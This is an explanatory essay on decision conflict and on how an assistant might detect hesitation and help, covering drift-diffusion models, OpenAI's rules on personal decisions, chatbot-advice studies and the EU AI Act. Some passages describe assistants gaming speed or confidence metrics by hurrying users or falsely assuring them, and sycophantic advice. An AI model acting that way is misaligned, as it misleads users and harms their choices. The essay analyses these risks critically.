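Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman argued in 2015 that overload appears when the options are complex, when the task is difficult, when people don't know what they want, and when they mean to choose and not just browse. Bhatia and Mullett summarise the argument in terms of the set of options, saying that adding options leads people to defer choosing more often if it changes which option stands out, how good the options are, how close they are in value, or which features they share.

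This fits the diners well. Forty more restaurants wouldn't hurt someone who knows she wants ramen, but they might well make Ines's evening worse. However, some of these conditions are the same conflict effects that later failed to replicate reliably, so even the conditional version of choice overload needs new tests. Sales and deferrals also don't measure how people feel. A larger set made Shenhav and Buckner's participants more anxious even though they had to choose either way.

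### Too much time on close calls

People who don't defer a hard choice may spend a long time on it. In *Irrational time allocation in decision-making*, Oud and colleagues (2016) studied people who had to divide their time among many choices. The sensible approach is to spend it where a good decision earns the most. Choosing correctly between $1.00 and $1.05 gains an average of 2.5 cents over flipping a coin, while choosing correctly between $1 and $3 gains a dollar. Participants spent too long on choices like the first and did not respond to incentives to spend more time on choices like the second.

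When the researchers limited how long people could spend on a decision, people used their time better. Such a limit cannot help someone who already divides her time well, because she could have stopped at that point by herself. The people it helped must therefore have been deliberating for too long.

The drift-diffusion model explains how people get stuck choosing between similarly good options. In the model, a person gathers evidence about the options until the evidence for one of them reaches a boundary. If the boundary is fixed, people tend to take longest when the options are closest in value, even though they have the least to lose by picking the wrong one. A boundary that falls over time shortens the delay, because people need less evidence the longer they deliberate, but it may not fall fast enough.

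In *The allocation of time in decision-making*, Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009) take a more favorable view of how people use decision time. They asked people to make 27 choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. A model that assumes people allocate their time optimally explained 54% of the variation in average decision time. This conflicts with Oud and colleagues' result less than it seems to, because people can be right to slow down on close choices and still slow down too much. If everyone took twice as long over every choice, the close choices would still be the slowest.

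It is harder to say whether Ines wastes her half-hour. She probably does if her two dinners are almost equally good. But the researchers in these experiments could put a value on both options, and if Ines cannot rank health against comfort, "almost equal" does not describe her dinners. A timer might also make her faster without making her feel better, as happened when Leng and colleagues imposed a deadline.

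### Weighing money against pain

Ines wants both of her meals, whereas in an approach-avoidance conflict, a single option has both something a person wants and something she dreads, as with a painful treatment that is likely to work.

Dundon and colleagues (2024), in *Cardiac-sympathetic contractility and neural alpha-band power*, created a mild version of this with 27 people. Each of 352 offers combined up to $1.50 with an electric shock that could be close to the worst the person could bear. Participants had to accept both or refuse both. They carried out only a few of the offers, after the session, to protect people wearing recording equipment, but participants could not tell in advance which offers would count.

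The researchers used each person's choices to identify the offers that person was about as likely to accept as to refuse, and labelled these high-conflict. The median response took 2.02 seconds for high-conflict offers and 1.66 seconds for the rest. In a drift-diffusion model, the delay was partly due to evidence building up more slowly, as we would expect when an offer's good and bad sides nearly balance. The decision boundary was also wider, which suggests that people required more evidence before committing.

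The wider boundary suggests that the same person became more cautious when the offer was hard. Wider boundaries were also associated with stronger heart contractions, a sign of bodily arousal.

An assistant could take only limited guidance from this. Choices were also less consistent for high-conflict offers, but that is close to true by definition, because the researchers identified those offers by their even odds. "Conflict" here means a close call, regardless of how the person felt about it. Ritz and colleagues also showed that a fitted boundary can mislead.

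Brain recordings give another reason to distinguish close calls from conflict. Senftleben and Scherbaum (2021), in *Mid-frontal Theta during Conflict in a Value-based Decision Task*, measured a rhythm at the front of the head that reliably gets stronger when people have to suppress a wrong response. Participants moved around a virtual world and chose between a small reward nearby and a larger one farther away. They took longer when the two were about equally attractive, but the rhythm did not get stronger. It got stronger when they switched away from the kind of reward they had just been choosing. An earlier study by Lin and colleagues found a stronger rhythm for close calls, so the question remains open.

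### Which signs go with reported distress?

Connecting behaviour with distress requires recording what people do and asking them how it felt, as Su and colleagues did. Participants rated the sets they had put off as more conflicting than those they had decided on at once. When they returned to a deferred set, they were less likely to pick the product they had originally rated highest, and differences in value affected their choices less. The extra time does not seem to have helped them find their favourite.

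We cannot tell whether putting off a choice made it worse, because participants decided which sets to defer, and the hardest sets may have been both the most deferred and the most inconsistent. Deferral may also bring relief. People who deferred more than about a fifth of the time reported less conflict over poor sets than people who rarely deferred, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

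The table sets this beside the other signs that an app could record.

| Sign | Relation to what people report | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Slow choice | More conflict when options are close in value; less when it is slow because the options are middling and not excellent | Ratings compared across sets |
| Changed mind | More common after anxious choices | Correlational |
| Deferral | Deferred sets feel more conflicting, but low value predicts deferral better | Correlational |
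| Keeping a default | Unclear; harder choices do not reliably cause it | Experiments that mostly measured behaviour |

None of these links is strong enough to identify an unhappy person. In Shenhav and Buckner's experiments, for instance, generally anxious people changed their minds only slightly more often than others. The strongest causal evidence comes from Leng and colleagues' experiments on taking several products, which show that the rules of a choice can affect how it feels, but not that a change in someone's behaviour means a change in her feelings.

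### A hard choice, a lasting habit or an illness

The conflict in these experiments lasted seconds, but medical decisions can trouble people for months. Researchers often measure that trouble with the Decisional Conflict Scale, which Annette O'Connor published in 1995. The standard version has 16 statements about whether a patient feels sure what to choose, knows the options and their benefits and risks, is clear about what matters most to her, has enough support, and thinks her decision is a good one. Scores run from 0 to 100. The scale's manual associates scores below 25 with going ahead with a decision, and scores above 37.5 with delaying or feeling unsure.

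A high total can therefore come from different problems. Ines knows all about her two dinners, so she would score well on information but badly on certainty and on knowing what matters most. A patient who doesn't know about a treatment's side effects could reach the same total without feeling torn.

Patients with higher scores also tend to report more regret later. This correlation doesn't show that conflict causes regret, since a frightening diagnosis with no good treatment could easily cause conflict, delay and regret. The link with delay also partly reflects the scale itself, which includes an item on whether patients expect to stick with their decision.

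The Decisional Conflict Scale measures difficulty with a single decision. Other questionnaires, including the one used in Costa-Gomes and colleagues' headset experiments, measure whether a person finds decisions hard in general. Randy Frost and Deanna Shows published a widely used example in 1993. They found that people with high scores were more likely to procrastinate and to have obsessive-compulsive symptoms, and that they took longer to make decisions in the laboratory. *Competence and Quality in Real-Life Decision Making* notes that procrastination has short-term benefits but generally leads to worse performance and long-term harm, so someone who keeps putting things off may feel fine each time.

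Indecision can also be part of an illness. The main American diagnostic manual lists indecisiveness nearly every day among the possible symptoms of major depression. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder may be unable to settle whether their hands are clean or the door is locked. In 2015 Paula Banca and colleagues asked 28 patients with the disorder to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. When the movement was hard to see, the patients took longer than people without the disorder, and a drift-diffusion model gave them wider decision boundaries, meaning that they needed more evidence before choosing. When the researchers paid for speed and penalised slowness, the patients lowered their boundaries, so their extra caution was at least partly changeable.

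A wide boundary in a dot task is far from enough evidence for a diagnosis. Ines's choice about Fridays may also have no correct answer, unlike the dot task.

We would learn more from how many kinds of decisions a person struggles with than from how long any one decision takes. If Ines orders lunch in a minute, books holidays easily and gets stuck only on Friday nights, her trouble is probably with these two restaurants. If she also spends half an hour choosing socks, rewrites short emails all evening and lies awake worrying about what she picked, the restaurants have little to do with it. A delivery app has access only to her dinner choices, which could look the same in both cases.

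## What should an assistant infer and do when a person wavers?

No single sign reliably shows that a person is torn, but an assistant can combine several. It first needs to know what each explanation for wavering predicts. The table gives predictions for Mara, Tom, Ines and Paul, and adds distraction, because a phone call can also make someone take half an hour to order.

| Sign | Varying tastes (Mara) | Easy indifference (Tom) | Decision conflict (Ines) | Poor options (Paul) | Distraction |
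|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split of choices | Mixed, but predictable from whatever her tastes depend on | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | As usual, with more mistakes |
| Response time | Short | Short once the options are familiar | Long, even after many repetitions | Short if he has stopped caring, otherwise often long | Long, even on unrelated screens |
| Deferral | Rare | Rare | Possible, after a long look | Common and often quick | An order left half finished |
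| Reversal | When her mood changes | Possible, without regret | More likely | Likely if something better appears | To correct a mistake |
| One option gets slightly better | Little change | Switches to it | Little change | Switches to it | May not notice |
| What the person says | "I want noodles tonight" | "Either is fine" | "I can't decide" | "They're both bad" | "Sorry, I was on the phone" |

Some predictions have better support than others. For the four diners, the row on small improvements follows from how we defined their cases. The rows on time, deferral and reversal describe average tendencies, found mostly in short experiments with consumer products and films. The column on distraction is based mostly on common sense.

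In principle, three of these signs are enough to tell the diners apart. The response to a small improvement separates Tom and Paul from Mara and Ines, speed separates Mara from Ines, and skipped Fridays separate Paul from Tom.

A person's own explanation could distinguish all five possibilities at once, but people do not always know why they are wavering or want to discuss it. Ines might say "either is fine" just to end the conversation. More than one explanation can also be true, as when someone is torn between the options and also pauses to take a phone call.

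### How sure can an assistant be?

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much each sign should change the assistant's estimate. For each explanation, we multiply its current probability by the chance of seeing the sign if that explanation were true. We then divide each product by the sum of all the products so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an assistant first treats varying tastes, easy indifference and decision conflict as equally likely. The person then chooses a meal slowly and later switches to the other one.

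| Explanation | At first | Chance of a slow choice | After the slow choice | Chance of a reversal | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying tastes | 33% | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2 | 4% |
| Easy indifference | 33% | 0.1 | 15% | 0.2 | 9% |
| Decision conflict | 33% | 0.5 | 77% | 0.4 | 87% |

The slow choice raises the probability of conflict to 0.5 / (0.05 + 0.1 + 0.5), or 77%, and the reversal raises it to 87%.

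But the assistant has not considered distraction. Suppose distraction was initially as likely as each of the other three explanations, and that distracted people choose slowly half the time and reverse 20% of their choices. After the same two signs, the probability of conflict is then only 61%, and the probability of distraction is 30%. The assistant was too confident because it left out a possible explanation.

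Conflict and distraction make a slow choice equally likely here, so the assistant needs a sign that differs between them, such as how quickly the person gets through the payment screen. If distracted people do this quickly half the time and everyone else does so 90% of the time, a quick payment would raise the probability of conflict from 61% to 70%.

The starting probabilities matter too. If only one person in ten were torn and the other two original explanations were equally likely, the slow choice and the reversal would raise the probability of conflict to 60% instead of 87%, even without considering distraction. An assistant would have to learn from its own users how common conflict is, because experiments on choosing products do not measure how often people feel torn over dinner.

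Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that each sign adds new information. With these numbers, each slow Friday multiplies the odds of conflict over easy indifference by five, so four slow Fridays would bring them to 625 to 1. But if Tom is slow every week because he enjoys reading menus, the fourth Friday adds almost no information to the first, and an assistant that ignored this would become nearly certain that he was in distress when he was content.

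### Matching the help to the person

Leaving people alone is best for Mara, who knows what she wants, and for the person on the phone, as long as her half-finished order is still there when she returns.

Picking a default suits Tom. The app could fill in the cheaper meal and let him change it with one tap. But it would need to record which orders it had suggested. If it filled in Thai every week and Tom accepted, his order history would soon look like that of someone who strongly prefers Thai. An app that learned from that history might stop showing him Italian food, even though its own suggestions had produced the pattern.

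Adding options helps Paul most. Low ratings, or Fridays he quickly skips, are better reasons than varied orders to look for new restaurants. Another good restaurant could also help Mara, but it might make Ines's decision harder.

A comparison may help Ines if she lacks information or has not thought about how much each difference matters to her. It should be short and show only the differences that are hard to weigh, such as health against comfort. If she already knows all this, the app could offer half portions of both meals, since people in Leng and colleagues' experiments felt less conflict over good products when they could take more than one. The app should not offer Paul half portions, because both of his options are bad.

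An assistant that is only 61% sure should choose help that does little harm if the guess is wrong. A small button offering half of each meal could help Ines, while Mara and Tom could ignore it. Hiding one restaurant would be riskier, because Mara might want it that night and would not know why it had disappeared.

### When is a question worth asking?

The assistant could also ask whether the person wants help. Suppose that help with comparing the meals is worth 3 points to a torn person and costs anyone else 2 points in annoyance, while leaving someone alone is worth nothing either way. These numbers are also invented. If p is the probability of conflict, the average value of helping without asking is

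3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2

Helping is therefore better than doing nothing when p is above 40%. At 61%, helping gains 1.03 points on average. If the assistant asked first and always got a true answer, it would help only people who were torn, and the average gain would be 3p, or 1.82 points. Asking first would therefore add 0.79 points, minus the trouble of answering the question.

At 87%, the question is worth only 0.26 points, because the assistant would usually have been right without asking. It is worth most at 40%, where helping and doing nothing look equally good until the person answers.

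These figures assume that people answer accurately. If one answer in five is wrong, the value of asking at 61% falls from 0.79 to 0.27 points, so a question that people answer carelessly may not be worth the interruption.

The stakes matter as well. If Ines were choosing a flat instead of dinner, the benefit of good help and the harm from bad help might both be a hundred times larger, but answering a question would still take her a few seconds. The assistant should then almost always ask. For dinner, it could ask her once and remember her answer.

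OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, takes a similar approach. Under the spec, a model should weigh how bad a wrong assumption would be against the inconvenience of a question. When a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume the user means Rochester, New York, and invite a correction. When a user wants a Valentine's card for her husband, it should ask what she has in mind, because a generic card would be of little use. A default meal for Tom is like the Rochester answer because it states an assumption he can easily correct.

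### What if quick choices count as success?

A developer who trains an assistant on feedback has to decide what counts as success. One possible measure is how quickly and confidently people choose, which is easy to record and often goes with clear preferences. But an assistant can also make people choose faster by giving them less to think about. It could show a countdown, recommend one meal firmly, or leave out the drawbacks.

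We can use the drift-diffusion model to estimate how hurrying a person would affect her choices. In the earlier example of the free dessert, a careful diner picked the slightly better meal 88% of the time and a quick one 62%. If an assistant hurried the careful diner until she chose like the quick one, she would pick the better meal less often, and her average decision time would fall from 3.05 units to 0.24.

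Hurrying lowers her accuracy by 26 percentage points and saves 2.8 units of time. It leaves her worse off if a wrong choice is worse for her than losing about 11 units of time. An assistant rewarded only for speed would hurry her whether she was choosing dinner or surgery. It would improve its score while making the user worse off, like the app that spoiled a favourite meal to make someone's orders more varied.

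Rewarding confidence has a similar problem. If Ines is leaning towards Thai, the assistant can make her more confident by telling her that Thai is clearly right, even if it has no reason to think so.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that "less time in the product" is often a sign of success. That makes sense for someone booking a doctor's appointment, but it would be a poor measure for someone deciding whether to have an operation, who may need to come back several times. OpenAI also described withdrawing an update that had made its model too agreeable, and said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness. A developer could ask people a month later whether they were still happy with their choice. Answers would arrive slowly and many people would not reply, but hurrying someone would no longer guarantee a good score.

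### OpenAI's rules on personal decisions

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that people bring ChatGPT "deeply personal decisions". In an earlier statement about optimising ChatGPT, OpenAI called its approach to these decisions "guiding—not deciding". Under this approach, if someone asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and help her weigh the pros and cons, without giving her an answer.

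The *Model Spec* of October 2025 includes a similar example, in which a user is no longer sure she likes a man and asks whether to leave him. In the reply OpenAI approves, the assistant tells her only she can decide and suggests thinking back to when her feelings began to change. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the assistant tells her that the relationship is over and that she should move on.

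This example belongs to a section with "root" authority, the highest level, which neither users nor developers can override. The advice on clarifying questions is only a guideline, so a model can depart from it when the context warrants. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update to the *Model Spec* on August 18, 2026. The listed changes concern teenagers, false premises, outdated guidance and clarity about what models can do, along with some unspecified small changes, with no mention of personal decisions.

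The breakup rule depends on the subject of the question, not on why the user is wavering. A user who has just noticed her doubts may learn a lot by thinking about when they began. But if she has gone over the same events every night for six months, she may already know the answer, and another list of pros and cons could prolong her distress. The assistant could ask what she has already considered, then choose how to help.

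OpenAI's rules are more permissive about picking a side when the user insists. In one approved example, the assistant flips an imaginary coin after a user demands that it take a side in a debate. A coin flip would serve Tom well, and it might also help Ines at dinner if she asked for it.

### What happens when people take decisions to chatbots?

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied how often people act on such advice. They randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to 20-minute conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies.

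Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed personal matters said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had received advice about hobbies. More than 60% followed high-stakes advice, and people followed it about as often as minor advice. Giving the model personal information about the participants raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

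The advice did not make people happier than talking about hobbies did. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed personal matters reported lower well-being than the control group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Some of the advice may have been useful in ways the well-being questionnaires missed. Participants reported their own behaviour, and some may have exaggerated how much they did. The study did not measure whether they had been torn beforehand, so we cannot tell whether the advice resolved any conflict.

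If most people follow a chatbot's recommendation, a torn person may well treat it as the decision, so the quality of the advice matters a great deal. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research by Cheng and colleagues in which language models gave more sycophantic advice than people did, flattering or agreeing with the person asking. It also describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. So people do not accept everything a chatbot recommends, but they may be less critical of bad advice that agrees with what they already want.

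In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025 to find out how often people hand over important decisions. They used language models to rate each conversation for "disempowerment potential", which includes cases where a user could come to believe something false, adopt the chatbot's moral judgements, or let it make decisions that depend on her own values.

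About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software. These ratings measure risk because the researchers usually could not see what users valued or did afterwards. They found signs that a user had acted against her own values in 0.018% of all conversations, or about one in 5,500. In one group of about fifty cases, people had sent messages, often to partners or relatives, that the chatbot had drafted or coached. Many regretted it, and some felt the words were not their own. The true rate is probably higher than 0.018%, since people who regret a decision may never return to tell the chatbot.

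The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave positive ratings more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, but much less often than average when a conversation contained signs that they had acted against their own values. A rating given right after a firm answer may therefore not reflect regret that comes a week later, and an assistant trained on such ratings could learn to give firm answers too readily.

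Developers often use ratings to train a preference model, which scores possible replies during an assistant's training. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to get an assistant to make people's decisions for them, then used one of these models to pick the best of up to 32 replies. Picking replies this way did not much change the share that made the decision for the person, so the preference model neither encouraged this behavior nor reliably discouraged it.

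These studies do not show whether a chatbot can recognise hesitation from the way someone writes. Some people state the problem openly. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations showing heavy reliance on the chatbot, in which users said they could not make a decision without crying or asked whether to shower or eat first. Language models can identify such statements, and their severity ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. A message like "Thai or Italian?" is much harder to interpret, since Mara, Tom, Ines and Paul could all have written it.

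### Is it paternalistic to help, or to refuse?

An assistant that steps in uninvited assumes it understands a person's difficulty better than she does. Tom would be right to resent a message telling him he seemed anxious when he was happily reading a menu. An offer he can ignore interferes much less than hiding a restaurant or imposing a countdown, but even harmless offers become tiresome if they appear every Friday.

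Refusing to decide can be paternalistic too. Suppose Ines has compared the meals for twenty minutes and asks the assistant to pick one. If it asks about her values instead, it overrules her decision to stop deliberating. Sharma and colleagues regard deference as harmful only when the person ends up with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that do not fit her own values. If Ines wants someone else to choose between two good dinners, the assistant should choose one.

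OpenAI's rule is easier to defend for a breakup, because the chatbot has heard only one side, the user may follow its advice, and the result may be hard to undo. But the rule seems to leave someone who has thought about her relationship for months with no way to get a straight answer. A chatbot should also be more directive in some cases, such as when someone describes violence at home, because her immediate safety matters more than helping her explore her feelings. Sharma and colleagues also argue that safety should come first in a crisis.

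Ines could avoid part of this problem by setting a rule in advance. On a calm Tuesday, she might tell the app to order the cheaper meal if she has not chosen by 7:15 on Friday. The app could then follow her instructions without having to work out why she has not chosen. She should still be able to cancel the rule on Friday, since she may find she really wants noodles.

### Is the struggle worth anything?

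Another objection is that some hard choices are worth struggling with. Sharma and colleagues argue that people must discover their values for themselves, so an assistant that supplies its own judgements may prevent this. Ruth Chang's view that people can settle some choices by committing themselves also supports the objection, since a chatbot cannot make that commitment for anyone.

The experiments give little reason to think longer deliberation usually helps. Su and colleagues' participants did not choose better when they returned to products they had put off, and Oud and colleagues' participants used their time better when they had less of it. But these people were making small choices and had little to learn about themselves. Someone who spends months choosing between two careers may change her mind about what she wants from work.

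The objection is a reason to think a choice through, but it is not evidence that distress is valuable. An assistant could ask a person to imagine an ordinary workday in each job, or help her find someone who does the work, and leave the choice to her. This might reduce her distress without shortening her deliberation.

The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) compared AI that gives advice with AI that encourages reflection. In the study, 3,793 adults in the UK and US worked through four scenarios designed to trigger common biases. Some had no AI, some could ask for its advice, some saw its advice automatically, and some saw advice that prompted them to reflect. AI could reduce bias, but the effect depended on how it presented its help and on which bias was involved, so an assistant can't rely on reflection for every difficult choice. One scenario tested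 the decoy effect, in which adding a worse option makes a similar but better one more attractive. This effect matters for any assistant that lists options, because a weak third suggestion could tip Ines towards whichever meal it resembles.

### Privacy and the law on reading emotions

To recognise conflict, an assistant has to collect information about how people hesitate, and this information is valuable to sellers. If an app knew that Ines was torn, a restaurant could pay the app to recommend its meal when she was most likely to give in, and she would experience this as help. An assistant that offers to break ties should therefore tell people whether anyone has paid to influence the result.

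Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety purposes. The European Commission interprets the ban in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

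Under the guidelines, the ban does not cover inferring emotion from written text. But according to the law firm Freshfields, they count keystroke patterns, or how someone types, as biometric data. It would probably be illegal for an employer's scheduling assistant to infer from an employee's typing rhythm that she is anxious about choosing between two shifts. The ban does not apply if the assistant draws the same conclusion from her message "I can't decide and it's making me miserable".

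A delivery app for ordinary customers is also outside the ban, because its users are neither at work nor at school. But if it inferred their emotions from typing patterns, the Act would classify it as high-risk.

The law's treatment of response times is less clear. The time between opening a menu and tapping a meal gives some information about behaviour, but it may be too crude to count as biometric data. Under the guidelines, data can be biometric without uniquely identifying a person. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that this may conflict with another part of the Act, which ties the term to the GDPR. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires unique identification.

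It is also unclear whether being torn counts as an emotion under the Act. The Act's examples include sadness, embarrassment and satisfaction but not indecision. However, the list is not exhaustive, and the guidelines interpret emotion broadly enough to include attitudes. An assistant that predicted which shift an employee was about to choose might be inferring an intention instead. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the ban probably doesn't cover intentions, while Freshfields reads the guidelines as including them.

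A system that falls outside the ban may still break other laws, including the GDPR, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in another article in the same series. An assistant can avoid inferring Ines's feelings from her typing by asking whether she wants help, and her answer would probably be better evidence.
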